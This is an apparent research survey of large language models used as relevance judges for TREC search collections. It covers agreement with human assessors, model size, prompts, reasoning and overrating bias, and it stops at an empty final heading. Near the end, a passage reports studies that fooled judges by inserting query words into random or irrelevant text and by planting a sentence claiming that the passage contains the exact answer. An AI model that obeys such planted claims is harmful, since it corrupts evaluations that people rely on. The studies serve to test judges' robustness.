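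Faggioli and colleagues also give a human benchmark, which the early models fall short of. GPT-3.5's κ with TREC's assessors on 2021 web queries was 0.26 on a two-way split, while a 1998 study found a κ of 0.52 between two sets of human judgments. But TREC topics in the 1990s came with written descriptions of what the searcher wanted, which the 2021 queries lacked.

Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) provide a closer benchmark in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, which repeated Voorhees's design on the TREC 2019 passages. The 43 queries came from Bing's logs and had no descriptions. Eight search researchers did the new labelling, with two assigned to each query. Their κ with the original assessors was only 0.11 to 0.19 with four relevance grades and 0.28 to 0.31 with two. Their κ with each other was higher, at 0.19 to 0.27 with four grades and 0.34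 to 0.47 with two.

Much of the disagreement came from different guesses about what the searcher wanted. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one annotator imagined someone who wanted to know how a speech disorder might affect a sibling. The other imagined a reader with medical knowledge who needed the specific types, and marked nearly everything else irrelevant. Annotators sometimes disagreed even when they interpreted the query the same way. For "is cdg airport in main paris", both looked for distances or travel times, but they disagreed about passages that said only that the airport is near Paris.

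Despite the low label agreement, the new labels ranked the systems much as the old ones had, with a mean τ of 0.88 using only the new annotators and 0.90 when the original assessors were included. The systems that changed rank most were rankers built on large language models or trained on their output.

The rubric-based judge that Dewan and colleagues tested on the 2019 passages agreed with TREC's assessors more than Parry's annotators did, with a κ of 0.25 on four grades and up to 0.46 on two. But the comparison is unfair to the annotators, who re-judged every passage that the assessors had graded 1 or higher but only 800 of those graded 0. People agree most about the zeros (87% of those 800 kept their grade), so the annotators' κ would probably have been higher on the full collection. It is safer to conclude that GPT-3.5's κ of 0.26 was much closer to human performance on this kind of query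 than the figure of 0.52 suggests.

Parry and colleagues also ranked the passages by the annotators' new grades and scored those rankings against the original labels, as they would score a search system. The best human ranking got an nDCG@10 of 0.81, and the best search systems reach 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored well above 0.81 might be better at predicting one assessor's opinions without being more useful to anyone else.

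### When a model and an assessor differ

When human judges often disagree with each other, some of a model's apparent errors could be the human assessor's mistakes. Three studies from 2026 examined the disagreements.

Mansour, Culpepper and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Human-vs-LLM judgments using the TREC Podcast Track*, had five models label 18,284 pairs of a query and a two-minute podcast segment. In 826 cases, the models' majority label and the TREC assessor's label were at opposite ends of the 0-to-3 scale. Three search experts independently judged a random sample of 22 of these cases and mostly agreed with the models. Krippendorff's α was 0.71 to 0.86 between each expert and the models, about as high as between the experts, and −0.55 to −0.77 between the experts and the TREC assessors.

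Those negative values exaggerate the assessors' unreliability because the pairs were chosen for extreme disagreement. Anyone who agreed with one side had to contradict the other, so one of the two was bound to get a very low α. The result is good evidence that many of the 826 labels are wrong, but these are under 5% of all the pairs, and nobody re-judged the rest.

The 2021 labels look especially doubtful. That year, all five models gave a 2 or 3 to 11.4% of the pairs when the assessor had given a 0, up from 2.5% in 2020. The τ between human and model leaderboards fell from 0.79–0.85 to 0.41–0.62. Mansour and colleagues see a problem in the original assessments, but also suspect that the models favour systems that match words. With one model's labels, the BM25 baseline rose from 18th place to 9th. Both explanations could be true, and 22 re-judged pairs are too few to distinguish between them.

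Benescu and de Jong (2026), in *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*, found 94 passages in the TREC 2019 collection that assessors had labelled 0 and GPT-5.1, with reasoning switched on, had labelled 3. They attribute 89 of these disagreements to assessor error, and some of these cases are convincing. For example, one passage for the query "cost of interior concrete flooring" gives a price range per square metre for polished concrete.

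Other cases depend on the labelling rules. For "do goldfish grow", assessors labelled 0 a passage stating that average ones are four to six inches long, without specifying in that sentence what "ones" are. Parry and colleagues found the same kind of passage among the nine that their annotators raised from 0 to 3. Some of their annotators had said that a passage which makes sense only in context could not count as relevant, even if it contained the answer, and under that rule the 0 is correct. For "example of monotonic function", Benescu and de Jong's 89 include a passage about a percentage that grew "steadily and monotonically" from one election to the next, which would be little use to someone studying mathematics.

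The two authors made these decisions themselves, and they say trained annotators should compare the labels before anyone concludes that models do better. Even if the authors are right about all 89, those are only about 1% of the collection's 9,260 labels.

Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, came to a less favourable view by asking models for their evidence. They had models mark the relevant text in Wikipedia articles where human assessors had already highlighted all of it. With one set of worked examples in the prompt, people had also highlighted about 62% of the text that GPT-4.1-mini marked in the 2009 collection, and the model found about 72% of the human highlights. Llama-3.1-8B marked more than half of the article in about 81% of cases in one test. It labelled about 90% of the relevant articles as relevant, but also 70% of the highly ranked irrelevant ones, so many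 of its correct labels are weak evidence that it had found the answer.

Saha and colleagues conclude that models can't replace human assessors, but their test treats one set of human highlights as the truth. Two people would also highlight different text, so some of the gap between the models and the human highlights is probably ordinary disagreement.

None of the three studies shows whether models or assessors are right more often overall. To find out, researchers would have to take a random sample of all the labels, including those where models and assessors agree, and have several people judge the items again without knowing where each label came from. If the topic has an author, that person should be one of the judges.

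### Can model labels count as ground truth?

Some researchers think no such test could qualify a model as the final authority. Soboroff, of NIST, argues against replacing human assessors, as do Clarke and Dietz. As Mansour and colleagues summarise it, their reason is that no clear line separates a model that judges from one that ranks. Faggioli and colleagues, who include Clarke and Dietz, present the case for using models as well as a fuller version of the case against, which has two main objections.

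The first is that relevance means usefulness to a person. Only the person who uses the results can say whether they were useful, and they may later change their mind. A model can predict that judgment, but on this view its prediction can't define the right answer.

Faggioli and colleagues reply that models don't get tired or bored, aren't influenced by the previous document, and have often been trained on more text about the subject than the assessor has read. If human labels are the standard by definition, no experiment could show that a model judges better than people.

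The objection is strongest for collections like TREC-4, where the assessor wrote the topic and knows what they meant by it. It is weaker for queries from Bing's logs, because the people who typed them never judged the results. The NIST assessor must infer a stranger's intent, as the model must. The assessor may still infer it more accurately, as a person who also uses search engines, but researchers can test whether that is true.

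Noise in human labels doesn't fully answer the objection either. As Faggioli and colleagues point out, disagreements between people usually don't change the leaderboard unless they have a systematic cause. Fourteen assessors have different biases, which partly cancel out over many topics, whereas a single model has the same biases on every topic. Using several models may not help much, since many were trained on similar web text. A model could therefore make fewer errors than the assessors and still produce a worse leaderboard.

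The second objection is that the evaluation is circular, because a search system that ranked documents by the judge's own labels would get a perfect score whatever its users thought of the results. Faggioli and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that the judge can be much larger and slower than any model that has to answer users quickly, and can have access to facts that the ranker lacks. The first part of that defence doesn't apply to a small judge, because a model cheap enough to run on every document may also be cheap enough to use as the ranker.

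## Do larger models give more accurate relevance labels?

Larger models match human relevance labels much more closely than the very smallest models do. Above a certain level of ability, though, size is a poor predictor of agreement, and using a newer generation of model or describing more fully what the searcher wants can matter more. The models compared date from 2022 to early 2026, and few of the comparisons vary size alone.

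### One prompt on five models

Farzi and Dietz gave UMBRELA's prompt to four models and took the figures for a fifth, GPT-4o, from the paper that introduced UMBRELA. They compared the labels with those of human assessors on passages from the TREC deep learning tracks of 2019, 2020 and 2023:

| Model (release) | κ, four grades: 2019 | 2020 | 2023 | κ, two grades: 2019 | 2020 | 2023 | τ: 2019 | 2020 | 2023 |
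|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.361 | 0.351 | 0.308 | 0.499 | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.893 | 0.943 | 0.911 |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 0.360 | 0.358 | 0.262 | 0.518 | 0.426 | 0.371 | 0.898 | 0.940 | 0.929 |
| Llama-3.3-70B (2024) | 0.266 | 0.247 | 0.233 | 0.447 | 0.344 | 0.391 | 0.869 | 0.911 | 0.946 |
| Llama-3-8B (2024) | 0.108 | 0.115 | 0.187 | 0.244 | 0.187 | 0.315 | 0.894 | 0.870 | 0.931 |
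| FLAN-T5-large (2022) | 0.050 | 0.036 | 0.062 | 0.292 | 0.231 | 0.209 | 0.862 | 0.717 | 0.868 |

On a four-grade scale, agreement with human labels (κ) mostly rises with model size. DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, matches GPT-4o on the two older collections, while FLAN-T5-large, with 783 million, is far behind on every collection. On the 2023 passages, κ is 80% lower for FLAN-T5-large than for GPT-4o, but agreement on how search systems rank (τ) is only 5% lower, because errors that affect all systems alike mostly cancel out.

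Much of the gap between large and small models is in choosing the exact grade. GPT-4o's κ is five to ten times FLAN-T5-large's when the labels have four grades, but only about twice as high when they have two. With two grades, FLAN-T5-large beats Llama-3-8B, which has ten times as many parameters, on the 2019 and 2020 data. A small model that can roughly separate relevant from irrelevant passages may still be very bad at telling a grade of 2 from a grade of 3.

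τ is stable except on the 2020 leaderboard. There, FLAN-T5-large has a τ of 0.717, which means it puts about 240 of the 1,711 pairs of runs (one in seven) in the wrong order, compared with about 50 for GPT-4o. One in seven is roughly the error rate of the non-expert "bronze" judges in the study by Bailey and colleagues. The prompt may partly explain the low τ, since shorter prompts gave FLAN-T5-large a τ of 0.81 to 0.88 in earlier work by Farzi and Dietz.

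The gap between large and small models is narrowest on the newest collection. GPT-4o's four-grade κ is more than three times Llama-3-8B's in 2019 and 2020 but only 1.6 times as high in 2023. The larger models may have memorised some of the older labels in training, since those have been public for longer, so Farzi and Dietz give most weight to the 2023 results. The mix of relevant and irrelevant passages can't explain the change between 2019 and 2023, because assessors marked 27% of the passages as a 2 or 3 in both years. But the queries differ, so the narrower gap is only weak evidence of memorisation.

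Some of the small models' errors are formatting failures, which affected fewer than 2% of each model's replies. Farzi and Dietz call these failures a significant cause of the differences in performance, but fixing all of them could raise Llama-3-8B's κ by a few hundredths at most, and it trails Llama-3.3-70B by 0.13 in 2020. The 2% figure excludes any replies from which the researchers' program took the wrong digit.

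Formatting errors can matter far more than this. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (Keller, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models on 3,000 labels from Robust04, a TREC collection from 2004. One model failed to return a usable label 1,515 times and had a κ of 0.24 on two grades, while the other ten scored between 0.63 and 0.80. Smaller models were especially prone to such failures. Software that restricts output to the permitted labels would prevent most of them, but the researchers didn't use any.

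Farzi and Dietz recommend the largest models for anyone who needs accurate individual labels, for example to train a search system, and say smaller ones may be enough for ranking systems. The advice fits their table, but the table can't show that size causes the differences in accuracy, because the models also differ in generation.

### Size within a model family

Comparing models from one developer and one generation removes some of this confusion. Balog and colleagues used UMBRELA's prompt with a smaller and a larger Google Gemini model from each of two generations. In the 2023 generation, κ on four grades for the 2019 passages was −0.002 for Nano and 0.139 for the larger Pro. In the 2024 generation, it was 0.268 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 0.204 for the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The four models ranked in the same order on the 2020 passages.

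Nano's labels were no better than chance, so size clearly mattered for the smallest model. Among the larger models, generation mattered more than size, since both 1.5 models beat the older Pro. With two grades, Flash and Pro were tied in 2019 (0.461 and 0.462), so they separated relevant passages from the rest equally well. Flash's advantage with four grades must come mainly from finer distinctions, such as whether a passage is a 0 or a 1.

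Keller and colleagues then tested two sizes each of OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen3, newer models all released in 2025. They had the models judge passages under many descriptions of each query and used a regression to separate the effect of the judge from that of the description. Replacing gpt-oss-120b with gpt-oss-20b lowered κ by 0.02 on the 2019 passages, 0.01 on the 2020 passages and 0.07 on Robust04. Replacing Qwen3-Next, which has 80 billion parameters, with Qwen3-30B lowered κ by 0.06 on the 2019 passages and 0.07 on the 2020 passages but raised it by 0.03 on Robust04.

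These differences are small for models that vary in total size by a factor of about three to six. One possible reason is that all four are mixture-of-experts models with only 3 to 5 billion active parameters, so they do similar amounts of computation per token. The results are therefore better evidence of how much memory a judge needs than of how much computation.

The standard has also risen quickly. Given TREC's original topics, nine of the 11 open models matched or beat the κ of 0.64 that Microsoft researchers reported for an in-house version of GPT-4 on the same Robust04 labels. Given only the query, gpt-oss-120b reached 0.41 on the 2019 passages and 0.39 on the 2020 passages, above GPT-4o's figures in the table.

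Larger models did not reliably give better labels in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) either. The paper tests models trained to sort search results, including Rank1 (2025) in versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The 7-billion version agreed with the assessors more than the two larger versions did in 60% of cases. The larger models did generally produce better leaderboards. This is the opposite of Farzi and Dietz's results, where size improved the labels much more than the leaderboards.

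### Prompts and query descriptions

A change of prompt can move label agreement as much as a change of model. Gienapp, Potthast and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs*, tested five models on the 2020 passages with two prompts, UMBRELA's and one from Arabzadeh and Clarke. They used each prompt alone and with eight labelled examples for the query. The table gives Krippendorff's α with the human labels on two grades:

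| Model (release) | Total parameters | UMBRELA | UMBRELA, examples | Other prompt | Other prompt, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 (2025) | 14 billion | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-Next (2025) | 80 billion | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 117 billion | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 (2025) | 229 billion | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | unpublished | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

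With UMBRELA's prompt, the smallest model had the lowest agreement, but with the other prompt it matched MiniMax-M2.1, which is 16 times larger. Adding examples helped it with one prompt and hurt it with the other. GPT-4o was almost as sensitive to the prompt, so this instability isn't limited to small models.

An earlier study by Alaofi and colleagues, summarised by Balog and colleagues, found more benefit from size. Its larger models agreed with people on binary labels about as well as people agree with each other, but only the largest commercial models did so on a graded scale. The larger models' labels also changed less when the prompt changed. Gienapp and colleagues may have found no clear effect of size because most of their models were already good enough. Their models were newer, and only one of the five has fewer than 80 billion parameters.

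Giving the model more information about the search can also make its labels more accurate. UMBRELA supplies only the query, without the description and relevance rules of a traditional TREC topic. Keller and colleagues had models write the missing parts. When the model writing them saw the query, one passage labelled relevant and one labelled irrelevant, the description raised gpt-oss-120b's κ on four grades from 0.41 to 0.46 on the 2019 passages and from 0.39 to 0.45 on the 2020 passages. Both gains are larger than the average effect of moving from gpt-oss-20b to gpt-oss-120b.

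The improvement seems to come mostly from the labelled passages. A description written from the query alone gave κ values of 0.37 and 0.40, no better overall than the bare query. Only one of the four judges, gpt-oss-20b, showed no improvement in its labels on the full scale with one labelled passage of each kind, so a small model may be less able to use the extra detail.

On Robust04, gpt-oss-120b had a κ of 0.56 with the original topics, which the assessors wrote, and 0.31 with descriptions that a model had written from the query alone. That difference of 0.25 is more than three times the effect of replacing gpt-oss-120b with gpt-oss-20b on the same collection.

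### The TREC 2025 relevance judgment task

Agreement was lower at every model size on a harder task. In 2025 the TREC RAG track invited groups to submit relevance labels as well as search results, and Upadhyay and colleagues compared 36 sets of labels with those of NIST's assessors on 22 queries. Each query was a "narrative" of two or three sentences. One asked how sport affects society, including athletes' pay, inclusion and the business side, and how equipment and training are changing.

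The organisers split each narrative into up to ten simple sub-narratives, and a passage's grade depended on how many it covered. An unrelated passage got a 0, and a passage with only general information got a 1. Covering one sub-narrative earned a 2, two or three earned a 3, and four or more earned a 4. The judge therefore had to check each passage against a list and count the matches, which is quite different from deciding whether a short passage answers a short question.

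The organisers submitted labels from both gpt-oss models at each level of reasoning effort. The names of the submissions indicate which prompts also listed the sub-narratives. The κ values were:

| Prompt | Reasoning effort | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative only | low | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Narrative only | medium | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Narrative only | high | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| With sub-narratives | low | 0.10 | 0.17 |
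| With sub-narratives | medium | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| With sub-narratives | high | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The larger model did better in all six comparisons, by 0.06 on average. This is the cleanest evidence that size helps in search, because the two models share a developer, a release date and a set of prompts. But size doesn't explain the results for other models. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship at its August 2025 release, scored 0.10, below gpt-oss-120b's score in every setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) scored 0.15, and GPT-4.1 (2025) scored between 0.14 and 0.19 depending on the prompt.

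None of these values is high. The best, 0.21, would be near the bottom of what people achieve on ordinary web queries in some studies and near the top in others. Having a second assessor label the same passages would show how much of the disagreement comes from model error. With only 22 narratives, differences of a few hundredths between individual submissions may be noise.

The choice of measure changes which judges look best. Upadhyay and colleagues also report an agreement fraction. Two sets of labels from one team scored 0.32 on it, just behind the best score of 0.34, even though their κ values were only 0.00 and 0.01. The researchers describe the comparison as pairwise and report it even for labels that have no κ, so the fraction probably counts how often a judge and the assessors put two passages in the same order. If so, that team's labels sorted the passages about as well as most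 others but used the grades differently. GPT-4.1 had the opposite result, with one of the highest κ values (0.19) and a fraction of only 0.21.

### Can reasoning make up for size?

High reasoning effort did not bring gpt-oss-20b close to gpt-oss-120b on the TREC 2025 labels, although it does in competition mathematics. The smaller model's best κ, 0.12, is slightly below the larger model's lowest-effort result with the same prompt. With one prompt, going from low to high effort changed κ by +0.03 for the smaller model and +0.01 for the larger. With the other prompt, the changes were −0.01 and −0.05. In this respect, the labeling task was more like OpenAI's test of health conversations than its mathematics test.

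Qwen3-30B (2025) allows a second comparison because Alibaba offers same-size versions with and without reasoning. Their κ values were almost equal, at 0.12 and 0.11, when the prompt contained only the narrative. When the prompt listed the sub-narratives, the reasoning version scored 0.13 and the other 0.05. This difference is plausible, since working through a list before answering should help with that prompt, but it rests on one submission of each kind.

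Reasoning has done little to improve simpler relevance labels. In *NormasTCU* (2026), which tests model judges on a search collection in Brazilian Portuguese, asking for a reason before the score did not clearly reduce the models' bias, meaning how far their scores were above or below the human average. Gienapp and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from reasoning. The two models with the highest agreement under UMBRELA's prompt, GPT-4o and Qwen3-Next, both answered without a reasoning stage. (The paper wrongly lists GPT-4o as a reasoning model.) Gienapp and colleagues suggest that relevance assessment may depend more on where a model draws the line between relevant and irrelevant than on reasoning.

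The results are very different when a judge has to choose the better of two answers. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models (2025) on RewardBench, a set of paired responses in which one is known to be better. The models saw every pair in both orders, so guessing would give 50%. Their accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Model | Reasoning | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks |
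|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | off | 64.0 | 44.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | on | 83.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | off | 86.5 | 46.6 | 71.6 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | on | 93.0 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | off | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | on | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |

Reasoning can make up for a model's smaller size on some kinds of question, with about the same computation. With reasoning on, the 1.7-billion-parameter model beats the 4-billion-parameter model without it on reasoning tasks and equals it on hard chat, but does much worse on safety. Reasoning multiplied the smaller model's computation by 1.3 to 2.9, while the larger model needs about 2.4 times as much computation per token as the smaller one.

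For safety, written criteria worked better than reasoning. A rubric defining a proper refusal raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model from 71.6% to 84.5%, about the same as the 4-billion model without a rubric. It raised the 4-billion model to 95.3%, above its score with reasoning. But a rubric lowered the score of the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, to 44.0%. With reasoning, that model stayed below 50% on hard chat and safety, so neither method made it usable on those tasks.

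The type of question probably explains why reasoning helps here but not with most relevance labels. RewardBench's reasoning tasks are largely mathematics and code, where a judge can check the steps and find the mistake. A judge choosing between a relevance label of 1 and 2 for a passage often has nothing further to work out, because the answer depends on how strict the assessor was.

### Judging summaries and citations

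Larger models also came closer to human ratings of public opinion summaries in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025). In the study, 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on a policy question and then rated a summary of other people's views on four qualities: how well it represented their own opinion, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether it would suit policymakers. Models then rated 900 of the same cases. Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B did poorly on all four qualities.

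Even so, no general-purpose model's ratings had a correlation above 0.4 with the human ratings on any quality, and the model with the highest average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), reached only about 0.20. Some disagreement is unavoidable because only one person rated each case, and another might have rated it differently. But a small model trained on such ratings reached about 0.48, so the general-purpose models could have done better.

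Checking citations is closer to relevance assessment, and the most expensive models had no clear advantage at it. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer et al., 2026) tested eight judges on a long report that covered 25 topics, from calculus to penguins. The researchers had altered about 60% of the report's claims to introduce errors or bad sources. Each judge assessed 624 pairs of a claim and a source, deciding whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim (1,248 decisions). For example, one claim called the Taylor series a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant but doesn't support the claim, because it defines the series as an infinite sum.

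The table lists the judges from cheapest to most expensive, with the cost per decision relative to gpt-oss-120b:

| Judge (release) | Relative cost | κ, source relevance | κ, factual support |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 1 | 0.523 | 0.590 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (2026) | 1.8 | 0.461 | 0.653 |
| GPT-5-mini (2025) | 2.1 | 0.636 | 0.649 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 5.5 | 0.542 | 0.580 |
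| Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | 9.3 | 0.343 | 0.632 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 14 | 0.463 | 0.615 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 30 | 0.322 | 0.675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 49 | 0.551 | 0.701 |

GPT-5-mini did best of the eight judges on source relevance, and cost about a twentieth as much as Claude Opus 4.6. Leung and colleagues emphasise its F1 score of 0.908, but a program that always answered "relevant" would score 0.885, higher than six of the eight judges, because that was the correct answer for 79% of the pairs. GPT-5-mini also had the highest κ, which is a more informative measure here.

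The low scores on source relevance may reflect unclear instructions more than a lack of ability. The prompt asked whether the source was on the same topic and whether it gave supporting information, which overlaps with the separate question about factual support. A judge that strictly required supporting information would reject the calculus textbook. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest κ on relevance but the second-highest on factual support, so it could evidently read the sources.

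On factual support, the two most expensive judges had the highest κ. Leung and colleagues treat all eight judges as indistinguishable because the confidence intervals of their F1 scores overlap. This overlap is a weak test, since all the judges labeled the same pairs and a direct comparison on those pairs could detect smaller differences. Larger models may have a modest advantage on the harder question, but a single report is too little evidence to establish one.

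The reference labels may also favour two of the judges. Six models produced the first version of the labels, and a person reviewed them all and settled the 378 decisions on which the models disagreed. The six included GPT-5-mini, which came first on source relevance, and Claude Opus 4.6, which came first on factual support. Leung and colleagues argue that this overlap between labellers and judges doesn't drive their findings, and the results on the disputed decisions partly support them. On those decisions, GPT-5-mini still led on source relevance, with an F1 of 0.832. But Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 0.672 on factual support, behind GPT-5.4-mini at 0.780, which cost about a ninth as much and hadn't helped make the labels.

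## In which direction do model judges err?

Most model judges are more generous than human assessors. On TREC's web-search passages, overrating (giving an item a higher relevance label than the assessor did) is usually much more common than underrating. This bias does not average out as random errors do, so it raises systems' scores and can change their ranking if it favours some systems over others.

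### Overrating in four small models

Yu, Li and colleagues ran the most direct test. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, gave variations of UMBRELA's prompt to four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and compared their labels with the assessors' on the TREC 2019 and 2020 passages. They counted how often each model graded a passage too high or too low. They also calculated its mean bias, which is the average of the model's grade minus the assessor's. With four grades, the results were:

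| Model | Overrated, 2019 | Overrated, 2020 | Underrated, 2019 | Underrated, 2020 | Mean bias, 2019 | Mean bias, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50% | 51% | 12% | 8% | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62% | 67% | 8% | 5% | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 54% | 55% | 10% | 7% | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 45% | 10% | 7% | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The first four columns make the tendency to overrate look stronger than it is. Assessors gave 56% of the 2019 passages a 0, which a judge can overrate but not underrate. A judge that picked one of the four grades at random would overrate 55% of all the 2019 passages and underrate 20%. Mean bias is a fairer measure because it is zero for any judge whose average grade matches the assessors'. The assessors' average in 2019 was 0.79, compared with about 1.25 for Qwen and about 1.52 for Gemma, which is slightly above the 1.5 that random grades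 would give.

Most of the errors were small. The models often gave an irrelevant passage a 1 or a 2 but rarely a 3. They differed much more in leniency when they had only two labels to choose from. Assessors marked 27% of the 2019 passages as relevant, Llama about 35% and Gemma about 61%. Yu and colleagues found less overrating when they had models grade on a four-point scale and merged the grades into two labels afterwards than when they asked for a yes or no. Models asked for a yes or no probably count some passages as relevant that are only on topic.

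### Words from the query

One cause of overrating is that models give too much weight to words that also appear in the query. Yu and colleagues took passages that both the assessors and the model had judged non-relevant and added one sentence at the start. For the query "do goldfish grow", there were three versions:

- an answer without the query's words, stating that "these orange cyprinids" get bigger throughout their lives
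- the query's words without an answer, in a sentence presenting "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of word grouping
- the query itself.

On UMBRELA's scale, the first version deserves a 2, because the passage now has an answer buried in other material. The other two versions contain no answer, so their scores should not rise. Most models gave the first version a 1 or a 2, and only the 1s are errors. Yu and colleagues treat the lack of 3s as a failure to recognise meaning, but a 3 would have been too high.

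The models differed most on the other two versions. Gemma graded the word-grouping sentence about as highly as the real answer, while Qwen mostly gave it a 0. When the added sentence was the query itself, Gemma gave most of the passages a 3, but Mistral and Qwen were much less affected.

*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) compared nine models on 4,222 passages from TREC 2021 and 2022. The models were GPT-4o and a smaller and a larger model from each of four developers. For every model, the passages it wrongly marked relevant contained more of the query's words (74% to 81% on average) than those it correctly rejected (64% to 71%). This doesn't prove that the words caused the errors, since passages that share words with the query may also be harder to judge.

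To test for a causal effect, Alaofi and colleagues inserted the query into strings of 100 random English words. With the shortest of three prompts, GPT-4 gave about 26% of these meaningless passages a grade of 3. GPT-4o was far less affected. Inserting the query into real but non-relevant passages generally caused larger errors in all the models, although GPT-4 usually raised its grade only to 1, which still counts as non-relevant when grades are reduced to relevant or non-relevant.

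Another, cruder manipulation added a sentence claiming that the passage contained the exact answer. All the larger models except Cohere's Command-R+ still gave random text a 0 every time, and they made only small errors on real passages. Larger models are therefore better at ignoring planted instructions, and the best of them can ignore a query surrounded by nonsense. They are less reliable when the surrounding text makes sense. This is more common in search, where many irrelevant passages are in the pool only because a word-matching system found the query's words in them.

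A judge's agreement with the assessors (κ) only roughly indicates this weakness. Across all combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between κ and the average error on passages with inserted query words was −0.68. The shortest prompt gave good agreement but left models considerably more vulnerable to the inserted words.

### Passage length

Length also affects small judges' grades. Yu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash shorten, lengthen or rephrase passages, and kept only the versions that the same model judged to have the same meaning as the original. Shortening a passage consistently lowered its grade, but switching between active and passive voice made no systematic difference.

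Lengthening passages raised low grades and sometimes lowered high ones. This is weaker evidence of a length effect, because a grade at either end of the 0 to 3 scale can only move toward the other end, whatever change is made to the passage.

Length appears to have little effect on large models' judgments. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023), the study of Microsoft's in-house GPT-4, tested whether longer prompts led the model to overrate documents. At the median length, the estimated effect was at most 0.06 of a grade in either direction. Alaofi and colleagues varied the length of their random passages from 100 to 400 words and found no consistent pattern, except that GPT-4 made more errors on longer passages.

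Mohtadi, Roitero and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments*, compared a large and a small judge directly. GPT-4o summarised each passage in at most about 80 or 120 tokens, and then GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B judged the full text and both summaries with UMBRELA's prompt. The table gives the percentage of passages that each judge labelled 0:

| Judge | Text | TREC 2019 | TREC 2020 | TREC 2024 |
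|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | full | 46.6 | 56.7 | 21.1 |
| GPT-4o | 120 tokens | 49.7 | 59.8 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o | 80 tokens | 50.0 | 60.6 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | full | 46.5 | 54.0 | 21.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 120 tokens | 55.2 | 62.7 | 35.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80 tokens | 55.4 | 30.0 | 13.3 |
| Assessors | full | 55.0 | 68.3 | 37.3 |

Summaries raised GPT-4o's share of zeros by three to five percentage points, bringing it closer to the assessors' share, and the length of the summary made little difference. GPT-4o's weighted κ on the 2020 passages stayed at 0.56. Llama's labels were much less stable. On the 2020 passages, its share of zeros rose from 54% to 63% with the longer summaries but fell to 30% with the shorter ones.

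A simple preference for long passages can't explain a rise followed by a fall. The 2020 passages were also short, so the summaries removed little text. Llama seems to react to small differences in wording, and this affected its leaderboards as well. When Mohtadi and colleagues scored the 2020 runs by mean average precision, the τ between Llama's leaderboard and the assessors' was 0.74 on full passages, 0.92 on the longer summaries and 0.60 on the shorter ones. For GPT-4o, it stayed between 0.87 and 0.92, but GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it was judging its own summaries.

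### Order of presentation

A judge's preference between two passages can depend on the order in which it sees them. Yu and colleagues sorted each query's passages into best, acceptable and unacceptable, and asked the four small models to choose the more relevant of two passages from different groups. They showed each model every pair in both orders and recorded a tie if it chose a different passage the second time.

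Ties made up between 24% and 45% of the results, depending on the model and collection. Nearly a third of the pairs were ties even when one passage was among the best and the other was unacceptable. But the models chose the worse passage in both orders only 4% to 10% of the time, compared with 25% for coin flips. When a model made the same choice in both orders, it was right 85% to 93% of the time.

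Qwen, the largest of the four, had the highest tie rate in 2019 (45%) but the fewest consistent wrong choices (4%). Llama, the smallest, had fewer ties (32%) and more consistent wrong choices (10%). A low tie rate alone therefore does not show that a judge is good.

Yu and colleagues count ties as a form of overrating, since the model fails to place the worse passage below the better one. But ties are more direct evidence that order influences the model, because a lenient judge could overrate both passages and still prefer the same one in either order.

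Running every comparison in both orders exposes this problem but doubles the number of judgments needed. Judges that grade each passage separately, as UMBRELA does, avoid it. They also avoid an order effect that Alaofi and colleagues describe in people, who may become stricter after seeing a very good document.

### Confidence on wrong labels

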